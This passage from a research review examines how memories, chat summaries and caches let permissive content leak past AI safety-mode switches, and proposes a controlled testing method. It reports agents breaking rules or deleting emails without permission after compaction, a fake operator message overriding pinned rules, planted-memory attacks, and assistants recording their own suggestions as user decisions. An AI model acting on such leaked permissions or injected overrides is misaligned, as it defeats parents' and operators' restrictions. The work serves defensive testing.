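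OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected apps such as email. *ZombieAgent* (2026), by the security company Radware, showed that the separation was incomplete and that a planted memory could still take effect whenever the user opened a new chat. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

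These reports show that a sentence saved in one ChatGPT conversation can control what happens in the next. None of them includes a success rate over many accounts, and OpenAI may have fixed the remaining problems since. Nobody used a planted memory to turn a strict mode into a permissive one, so the reports don't show whether a stored permission would override ChatGPT's content rules.

### Permissions that outlast their setting

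*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) comes closest to that question. It examines cases where a user legitimately gives an agent permission and the permission still works after the circumstances change. The researchers analysed how eight commercial agents handle consent and reproduced the problem on three of them. Matching permissions more closely to the situation reduced the exposure but didn't remove it, because the agent still acted later than the user had agreed.

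Little other research covers this kind of state. *Always-On Agents* found that only 72 of 435 works on persistent agents dealt with authority. It describes permissions granted for one purpose that come to cover another, usually with no mechanism to detect the change. The permissions in this research mostly concern actions, such as using a tool or reading a file. Permission to write explicit scenes is different because an application can block a tool call outright but has to rely on the model or a filter to judge a scene.

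None of the experiments in this section saved a persona or permission in one content mode and then read it in another. They changed the memories, the memory system, the model or the task, and PersistBench also changed the instructions for using memory, but none changed the rules about permitted content. In PersistBench, telling models to ignore memory by default reduced both kinds of failure, but it also reduced useful personalization.

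This gap could matter because of where saved memories are placed. Tenable found that ChatGPT puts them in the system prompt, as PersistBench did. When the writer types "don't tone anything down" in a chat, it is a user's request, and a strict rule in the system prompt should outrank it. Once the assistant saves that sentence, it may appear alongside the strict rule in a new chat's system prompt. No one has tested whether models then treat it as a fact about the user or as an instruction with the provider's authority.

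*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether an agent saves a user's claim in one chat and gives in to it in the next. Between the two chats, the benchmark clears the conversation history, the agent's working notes, temporary tool results and the cache, and keeps only the user profile and memory. With a small change, it could also test for leakage across safety modes. A tester could save a permission under a permissive system prompt, clear the same things and start the second chat under a strict prompt. Any difference from an account with a neutral note would then have to come through the profile or memory.

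## Experiments on summaries that lose safety rules

A strict rule can also stop working because it disappears from the model's input while the permissive history stays. In a long conversation, compaction can cause this by replacing older messages with a summary, even if no one changes a setting.

### From turn 3 to turn 60

Suppose the thriller writer pastes a chapter into a new chat and asks for comments. At turn 3, the writer adds, "My daughter will use this chat from now on. Nothing violent, even if she asks." The daughter then spends weeks making up stories about the fox, and the chat grows too long for the model's input. Compaction takes four steps.

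1. The application counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when they reach a set share of the model's limit, for example 80% of 128,000.
2. A language model, often the same one that answers the user, receives the conversation and an instruction to summarize whatever it will need to continue.
3. It writes: "The user writes crime thrillers in a blunt, bloody style. Current project: stories about a fox lost in a wood. Next: the fox meets a badger."
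4. The application removes the older messages from the input and puts the summary in their place.

At turn 60, the daughter asks for a fight between the fox and the badger, "like in the thriller". The model's context now contains the system prompt, the summary and this request. Every line of the summary is true, but the summary describes the thriller's style and omits the restriction.

### Violations before and after a summary

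Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of harmless tasks. The last request invited the agent to break the rule. Software then checked the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address. Seven models each completed nine such tests three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

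No model broke a rule when the whole conversation was in the input. After one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Models given no rule did what it would have prohibited in 47% of runs, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs after compaction, while GLM-5.1 never did. But GLM's good result came mainly from its summaries. In a separate test with 15 runs per pairing, GLM broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's. A provider that saves money by having another model write the summaries could therefore cause an assistant that usually follows safety rules to break them more often.

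Chen found that agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary had lost it, and in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had lost the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%, very similar to Chen's figure), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the restriction survived.

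Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a password file. A parent's ban on frightening scenes is more like a spending limit, because a model has no general reason to refuse to describe a fight between a fox and a badger.

Chen also forced compaction in every run and kept the summaries very short. In a test of different word limits, agents broke the rule in 7% of runs at 300 words and 28% at 15 words. An assistant that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules than the headline figure suggests.

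### One summary after another

A chat that continues for months may be compacted many times, and each new summary builds on the last. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested repeated compaction on 20 public configuration files, in which developers list rules and commands for their agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly halved the text, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. 53% of the rules remained after one round, and 10% remained after five.

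The test was severe because it halved the text five times, leaving about 3%, whereas a real chat adds new material between compactions. Before counting the rules, the researchers also cut off any output past the length limit, so some of the lost rules may be ones that Sonnet had kept near the end. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have survived all five, so rules that survived the first round were somewhat more likely to survive the next.

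Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer and more realistic work. Agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules that barred them from copying the original, basing their version on it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The instruction for writing summaries had included a specific request for constraints that should persist.

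Part of this increase probably comes from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The two GPT models also went through compaction more often at the lower thresholds, so they contributed more of the later summaries.

The agents mostly kept their progress on tasks after compaction. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, though GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when compaction started early. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, if a fox story continues smoothly after compaction, a parent can't tell from it that the restriction is gone. Losing the rules wasn't why the agents cheated, however, because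 the cheating began before the first compaction.

The same researchers examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and identified 269 instructions. When a session was next summarized, the summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A parent's instruction of "nothing violent" belongs in the second group, so 37% may be the most realistic estimate of how often a single summary would drop it. However, programmers' instructions are a rough substitute for a parent's.

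Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in material that looks more like ordinary chat. They joined about 128 real ChatGPT conversations on similar topics into histories of roughly 100,000 tokens and added a restriction to the first message. Most of the methods they compared kept almost none of these restrictions (1.1% on average). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept more but still lost most of them. The joined conversations changed subject far more often than one child's chat about a fox would, and most of the summarizing models were small. But each restriction began with "For the rest of this session", so a careful summary should have included it.

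Across all three types of conversation tested, the average was 17%. Results were much better with shorter histories. The best method kept about 90% of the restrictions with 10,000 tokens of agent work, so a parent's rule is most at risk in a long chat.

### Absent, weakened or attached to the wrong thing

A summary can mention a rule and still make it useless. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, distinguishes three kinds of failure, which the fox stories can illustrate:

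- **The rule is absent.** The summary doesn't mention violence at all.
- **The rule is weaker.** "Nothing violent, even if she asks" becomes "prefers gentle stories", which the daughter's next request can override.
- **The rule is attached to the wrong thing.** "No violence in the fox stories" keeps the ban but ties it to the fox instead of the daughter, so a new story about a wolf falls outside it.

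A keyword search would find the first failure but could miss the other two. In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, people checked a sample of the compressed rules and judged that 28% of the entries an automatic test had marked as preserved were weaker than the originals, often because a qualifying phrase was missing. The third failure has the least evidence, and Santos-Grueiro found few examples of it.

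Santos-Grueiro also replayed records of real agent tasks while reducing the space available for the conversation. Rules always survived in a protected part of the input but not in the ordinary history, where the type of failure depended on the software. One version of the agent software OpenHands removed the rule once the history no longer fitted, while another, which wrote summaries, weakened it every time. None of the original tasks had come close to filling the available space, so the replay does not show how often these failures happen in real use.

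A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. In another test of five models, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe actions in 90 runs. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them, so the true rate of unsafe actions in such runs could be as high as 14% (95% upper bound). The agents' tool descriptions also contained hints of the rule in every run, and the final request was neutral. Chen's requests invited the violation, as the daughter's request for a fight does, which suggests that a lost rule matters most when someone asks for what it forbade.

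### Keeping rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy, pinning, copies the rules into a protected list and adds them back word for word after every compaction. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. The list took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents refuse too often, since they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full conversation.

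The application first has to recognize which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any restriction into a separate list. This kept 90% of the restrictions from the joined ChatGPT conversations. Models then chose the permitted answer to a two-option question 93% of the time, up from 54%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini recognized all the safety rules in their test when they were phrased as commands, but only 62% when phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking the model whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe raised the figure to 90%. "My daughter has nightmares about dogs" is also a restriction phrased as a statement.

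Restoring a rule may also not be enough if the summary has already changed the task. In the email test, restating the restriction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had turned "suggest emails to delete" into "delete them", so the restored rule contradicted the agent's description of its own job. Similarly, a pinned ban on violence would have to override a summary that lists a bloody fight as the next scene.

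Pinning also can't establish who has the right to cancel a rule. Chen added a fake operator message saying that a new policy replaced the pinned ones, and violations rose from zero to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules only reduced this to 10%. A child wouldn't need a sophisticated attack, because "Mum says the rule is over" comes from the same account as the original restriction. A PIN-protected setting doesn't depend on the model to judge who is typing.

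Pinned rules must also fit in the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro simulated 48 cases designed to overload that space. With pinning alone, the model continued with an incomplete set of rules in 25 of them. A check before each request stopped the system in all 25.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that rules disappear because a conversation is rewritten, not because it is shortened. They note that agents solve as many coding tasks when the software replaces old tool results with placeholders as when it summarizes them. But that comparison counted solved tasks, not surviving rules, and placeholders don't change the user's messages. Chen found that cutting the oldest messages led to more violations than summarizing did (38% versus 26%). A method that kept the oldest message led to no violations, because that message contained the rule.

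### Memories that lose the limits on their use

Shah and Kathrotia also describe a similar loss in saved memory, called authority collapse, in which an assistant saves a claim but drops the information that limited its use. They report that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, and that labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that followed. Both results come from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), but the details in that paper suggest that the problem is less universal and the remedy less complete than Shah and Kathrotia report.

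Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as a tool or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never accepted it. Seven models then saved memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

A combination counted towards the 48 if it made even one unaccepted claim appear to have the user's approval. On average, combinations did this to 17.8% of the unaccepted claims, with rates from zero to 44%. The one combination that never did this had saved none of the claims. The models left out most unaccepted claims, but about two-thirds of the ones they saved lost their limits.

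Models couldn't make up for the loss of the source. In a separate test, they acted on 50.3% of the claims the user had never accepted and 49.4% of those the user had made.

The finding that labelling stopped all unauthorized actions comes from one system, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the memories and acted on them while Qwen3.7-Max predicted the labels. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the system completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In the test with all seven models, correct labels reduced unauthorized actions from 50.3% to 5.8%. Most of the remaining unauthorized actions came from GPT-5.4 mini, which still acted on 33% of the unaccepted claims.

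The same loss could affect a permission given in a looser mode. Suppose the assistant offers to leave everything uncensored from now on, and the writer ignores the offer. If the assistant saves "wants everything uncensored", it has recorded its own suggestion as the writer's decision. Even if the writer accepts the offer for the thriller only, the saved note may omit that condition. Zhan and colleagues changed the source of a claim, not the mode in which someone made it. An application could add a label such as "permissive mode only" and leave the note out of every strict-mode request, so the model wouldn't have to interpret the label.

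### Rules in settings and rules in chat

Where a rule is stored largely determines whether compaction can remove it. Chen tested three models with five company policies and found no increase in violations when the policy was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry within the conversation.

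A children's setting is therefore not exposed to this loss if the application resends it in the system prompt with every request. Custom instructions should also be safe, as should saved memories if the application inserts them separately each time. A restriction that a parent types into the chat can be lost once the chat is long enough for compaction. So can a mode notice that a developer adds only once, partway through a conversation, unless the software exempts system messages from the summary.

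Most of these experiments used agents that send emails, edit files or make purchases. Summaries of chatbot conversations should also lose safety rules, because the summary is text in both cases. The violation rates may differ, since a filter might still block a gory story, and a model might keep a story for a child gentle without being told.

None of the experiments combined a lost rule with a permissive history. Chen's agents had done only harmless work before the final request, so their violations show a return to default behaviour. Separately, the session-summary cases in *HarnessSafe* showed that planted content can survive a summary and reach an agent in a later task. If a summary kept the thriller's style but lost the parent's rule, the fox story could be more violent than the assistant's default, but nobody has measured by how much.

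## How to test whether a mode switch is clean

To find out whether earlier conversation affects answers after a mode switch, a tester can set up accounts that differ only in their conversation history, such as whether it includes a thriller, and switch them all to the strict mode. The tester then sends every account the same harmless requests, such as one for a story about a fox, and counts the answers that break the strict mode's rules. Repeating the test with one carrier of conversation state removed at a time can then locate the leak.

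### Modes, carriers and requests

The tester first lists the product's carriers and the modes a user can reach. Both lists go out of date quickly. Jarin and colleagues dropped Meta AI and Perplexity from their audit because both products removed long-term memory during the study.

The test requests, or probes, should ask for harmless content that the looser mode allows and the strict mode forbids, such as swearing or bloodshed in fiction. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, lists the areas where ChatGPT's rules are stricter for teenagers. Of these, violence in a story is the most suitable. Nobody should try to get sexual content from an account that poses as a child's. Messages about self-harm or eating disorders are also unsuitable because they could trigger safety notes and human review, which would change the account under test.

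A short pilot on new accounts shows which probes are useful. A probe can't reveal a leak if both modes refuse it, and it adds noise to the baseline if the strict mode often grants it even on a new account.

Some probes should ask for the forbidden material directly, such as by asking for the badger to swear at the fox. Others should ask only for a bedtime story, so that any cruelty in the answer is unprompted. The tester should count failures on the two kinds of probe separately, because a parent may care much more about the second.

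Another set of probes should test for needless refusals with requests that the strict mode allows but that resemble forbidden ones, such as how a window catch works or how to bandage a fox's bleeding paw.

### Three histories and their controls

The permissive history is the thriller, and the neutral one is a conversation about recipes of similar length. Both should take place in the looser mode so that they go through the same switch. If the provider applies a new setting only to new chats, a direct request for gore will succeed in both old chats. Subtracting the recipe result from the thriller result will then correctly show that the thriller didn't cause the failure.

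To identify that coverage failure, the tester needs another group of accounts that discussed recipes in the strict mode from the start. If these accounts follow the rules but the recipe accounts that were switched to strict mode don't, the switch didn't take effect.

The third history consists of refusals and tests the opposite direction. The tester starts in the strict mode, collects a few justified refusals, switches to the looser mode and sends the harmless requests. The control accounts also start in the strict mode, but they discuss recipes. Ideally, they would instead discuss the same subject as the refused requests, since Jordan found that even a harmless question can make a model less willing to answer the next one.

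The tester also has to confirm that the assistant saved something from the permissive history. If it never saved "wants nothing toned down", a clean result after deleting memory doesn't show that deletion works. Before their main audit, Jarin and colleagues tried several ways of getting 12 sample facts into memory. For most products, pasting in text that contained words such as "remember" stored more facts than directly asking the assistant to remember them. A tester should therefore try both an explicit request and an ordinary conversation, and save a copy of the memory page before and after the switch.

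### Switching, waiting and scoring

The tester assigns accounts at random to one of four switches:

1. Turn on the strict mode and continue in the same chat.
2. Turn on the strict mode and open a new chat, with memory still on.
3. Turn on the strict mode, delete all chats, memories and custom instructions, and open a new chat.
4. Create a new account in the strict mode.

Each chat should receive only one probe, because the first answer becomes part of the history for the next. This takes a lot of work for the first switch, where every probe needs its own copy of the thriller. Developers can supply a ready-made transcript through a provider's programming interface, but Jarin and colleagues found that these interfaces don't include the consumer apps' long-term memory, so they automated a web browser instead. A person logged in and solved the tests meant to keep out bots, and a script then ran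 the sessions, which took about 400 hours. A tester could use the programming interface to study transcripts and a browser to study memory.

The basic test for permissive residue needs 1,400 answers, with 200 after each of the two histories for each of the first three switches and 200 on new accounts. Repeating the deletion test after 48 hours and again after 31 days, when OpenAI's 30-day deletion period has passed, would take another 800. Each round needs its own accounts because an early probe could put the deleted information back into memory.

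Whoever scores the answers should receive them in random order, with no sign of which history preceded each one. An answer can still reveal its history, for example by mentioning the thriller's detective. An automated judge can do most of the scoring if people check a sample. The two people who labelled the sample for Jarin and colleagues worked independently and agreed closely (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The choice of judge also mattered, since GPT-4.1 matched the final labels 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini.

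When failures are rare, a judge's labeling errors can outnumber them. A judge with 94% accuracy mislabels about 12 of 200 answers, while a good strict mode might produce only four real failures. Subtracting the baseline removes errors that are equally common in both groups, but it can't remove the bias of a judge who knows which answers followed the thriller.

Some attempts will produce neither an answer nor a refusal. DeVilling recorded successes, policy refusals, rate limits and errors separately, and after a rate limit counted only the final result of the retry. *HarnessSafe* never counts an unfinished run as safe. A mode test should follow both rules. It should also record separately any answer that a filter removes after the model has started writing it, because the filter protects the user but the model may still have been continuing the thriller.

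### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the tester collects 200 answers for each combination of history and switch, using a different account for each answer.

| Switch to the strict mode | What could still carry the thriller | Rule-breaking answers after the thriller | Rule-breaking answers after the recipes | Carryover effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
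| Same chat | Transcript, memory, past chats | 22 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 9 points (4 to 14) |
| New chat, memory on | Memory, past chats | 9 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 2.5 points (−1 to 6) |
| New chat, everything deleted | Undeleted copies, account flags | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 0 points (−3 to 3) |

The approximate interval comes from the usual formula for a difference between two rates:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

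Here p₁ is the failure rate after the thriller, p₂ is the failure rate after the recipes, and n is the number of answers in each group. For the same chat, p₁ is 0.11, p₂ is 0.02 and n is 200, so the difference p₁ − p₂ is 0.09 ± 0.048.

The whole interval for the same chat is above zero, so the thriller is affecting the answers. Opening a new chat lowers the effect by 6.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 12, so the old transcript caused at least part of the leak.

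The result for the new chat is inconclusive, since memory may add nothing or as much as six points. The test supports the conclusion that the transcript caused 6.5 points of the leak, but not that memory caused the other 2.5. The tester would need about 800 answers per history to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4.5%.

After deletion the two rates were equal, though the test could have missed a leak of up to three percentage points. If a clear difference had remained, the tester would next have checked for copies that the deletion missed and for account flags. Failures that disappeared on a new account would have supported either explanation.

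Removing carriers one at a time can miss a carrier whose content is duplicated elsewhere. If the saved note and an old chat both contain "don't tone anything down", deleting the note may change nothing because the assistant can still find the sentence in the chat. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the note has no effect. Adding carriers one at a time avoids this. The tester saves only the note on one clean account and only the old chat on another, then runs the probes on each. Zhang and colleagues could rule out such duplicates in *HarnessSafe* because removing any one critical element prevented at least nine in ten of the successful attacks.

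A perfect score also needs an interval. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent answers is

(1 − r)²⁰⁰

A mode that fails 1.5% of the time would pass the test about one time in 20. At that failure rate, a child who asked for a story every night would get a bad one five or six times a year. Smaller tests can miss much higher failure rates. ChatGPT refused none of DeVilling's 40 control requests, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 8.8%.

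### Errors that create or hide a leak

The intervals in the example assume 200 independent answers. If the tester had sent 20 probes from each of ten accounts, answers from the same account would probably resemble one another, because they share a memory and any account flags. The effective number of answers is then

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of probes per account and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers from one account are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a ρ of 0.2, the 200 answers are worth about 42. The interval for the nine-point effect widens to about −1 to 19, and the clearest finding in the table becomes inconclusive. Many accounts with a few probes each are therefore better than a few accounts with many.

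Heavy use of one account could also change how the assistant treats it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. This training covers knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, so gory stories may not trigger it. If a similar system did cover them, the assistant would become stricter with an account that asked for gore all day, which would hide the leak.

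A model update during testing can make a clean switch look leaky or hide a real leak. On 6 August 2026, in the middle of the Youth AI Safety Institute's first round of ChatGPT tests, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model. From that day, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to one version in ordinary ChatGPT and an older one in the company's coding tool. If a tester ran all the thriller probes before such an update and all the recipe probes after it, the result would mix the effect of the history with the effect of the new model. Alternating between the two histories throughout the same hours avoids this. The tester should also keep any setting for how much effort the model uses the same throughout.

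The settings page is better evidence of the current mode than the assistant's own answer. ChatGPT could repeat a tester's stated age of 13 while the account stayed in the adult version. Sending a request that the strict mode reliably refuses on new accounts is a useful second check.

A full test produces many comparisons. Even if nothing leaks, on average one in 20 will look significant at the usual 5% level. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison before collecting any answers.

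### What developers test now

Recent system cards cover parts of this procedure. A system card OpenAI published in August 2026 includes its first dedicated tests for users under 18. It also reports simulated conversations about mental health, in which a model plays the user and responds to the assistant's answers, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last. These simulations don't always match live use. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users.

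OpenAI ran most of the content tests without the filters and other protections that surround the model in ChatGPT. This shows what the model itself tends to write, and a carryover test should do the same where possible, because a filter can hide residue. However, it doesn't measure what a child would see. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran the under-18 tests with the teen protections on. Those scores measure how well the teen mode works, but not whether months of adult chats would weaken it.

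Anthropic reports how Claude Mythos 5.1 performed on single-message tests, longer conversations and needless refusals. It also tested the model on its consumer website, where the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour. This is a reason to test the finished product too, because testing without those instructions could make a mode look worse than it is.

The closest published test to a mode switch is OpenAI's test of "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle tasks across email, chat and other apps. In 49 test runs, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. The agent adapted correctly in 45 runs, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. OpenAI considered the other four runs somewhat ambiguous.

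The 17 successes are encouraging for explicit switches, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16% (95% upper bound). The test measured what the agent did with its permissions, not the content it wrote.

Dots had more trouble with unannounced changes. In a second test, they worked through a series of tasks in the same environment, and the limits on what they could do often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% of those with ten. None of the violations was severe. One example was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

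The rate may have risen without the agent becoming worse at respecting limits, because a run with 12 tasks has more opportunities for a violation than a run with seven. If OpenAI counted a run as a violation when any of its tasks had one, and the risk per task stayed the same, the rate would rise from 8.6% to about 14%. The rest of the increase could be due to the longer history or to chance. A control with equally long runs whose limits never changed would help separate these explanations.

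OpenAI tested a carrier directly by rating its safety summaries, in more than 4,000 evaluations according to NeuronFeed. An equivalent test for a mode switch would read each saved memory and check whether it records that the user gave a permission only for the thriller.

### What researchers and standards bodies recommend

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends five tests for assistants with persistent memory: resistance to planted content, leakage of private information, effects of outdated memories, persistence of harmful influence across sessions, and whether cleaning and reviewing memory works. It suggests measuring how often planted content spreads to later sessions and how often safety limits survive adversarial conversations of more than 50 turns. It presents these measures as illustrations that still need validation.

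The test for outdated memories is the most relevant to a mode switch, because a permission from a looser mode becomes outdated when that mode ends. Kasneci and Kasneci don't propose a control with a neutral history. Without one, a count of broken limits after 50 turns would mix failures caused by drift, weak rules and carryover.

Security guidance mostly covers deliberate attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, listed memory poisoning first in its 2025 guide to threats against AI agents, and recommended isolating sessions, checking what enters memory and cleaning it regularly. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes attacks that poison an agent's context through its memory or a single conversation thread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends adversarial testing to find risks that standard benchmarks miss, as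 Jarin and colleagues note.

Session isolation would help with a mode switch too, but it usually means keeping one user's data away from another's. The thriller writer's preference belongs to the same user and got into memory legitimately. A product could therefore block every planted memory, keep each user's data separate and still put the thriller's cruelty into the fox story.

### From a located leak to a remedy

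A provider can locate a leak more directly than an outsider because it can record what enters each request. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of state, such as when the application writes a memory, summarizes a chat or restores an earlier version. Each record identifies the text that went in, the text that came out, its source and the permissions in force. Simple software can then check whether a permissive instruction or a labelled note is still in the model's input after a switch. This software can't detect whether the model's style still resembles the thriller, so the provider would also need the probes.

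Some servers keep a conversation's key-value cache active after the application abandons part of the conversation, so text that has left the input can still affect the model. Caches that match exact text don't have this problem. In their survey, Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open models in which the leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure.

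The table gives a remedy for each location. The results in the middle column are strong clues but not proof, especially when two carriers hold the same information.

| Location of the problem | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The effect disappears in a new chat | Start a new chat at the switch, or leave out old replies |
| Compaction summary | Failures begin after compaction | Pin the strict rules and rewrite the summary |
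| Custom instructions | The effect disappears when the tester blanks them | Keep separate instructions for each mode |
| Saved memory | The effect disappears when the tester deletes the notes | Label notes by mode and leave permissive ones out |
| Recall of past chats | The effect disappears when the tester deletes old chats | Search only chats from the current mode |
| Copies that survive deletion | The effect remains after deletion but not on a new account | Delete summaries and other derived copies too |
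| Active server cache | Abandoned text still affects answers | Rebuild the cache at the switch |
| Semantic cache | Different accounts receive the same stored answer | Divide the cache by mode |
| Filter that rereads old messages | Harmless requests fail until a new chat | Judge the new request separately |
| Account flag | Needless refusals stop only on a new account | Add an expiry date and a way to appeal |
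| Coverage failure | Switched accounts fail equally after either history | Apply the mode to every feature and open chat |
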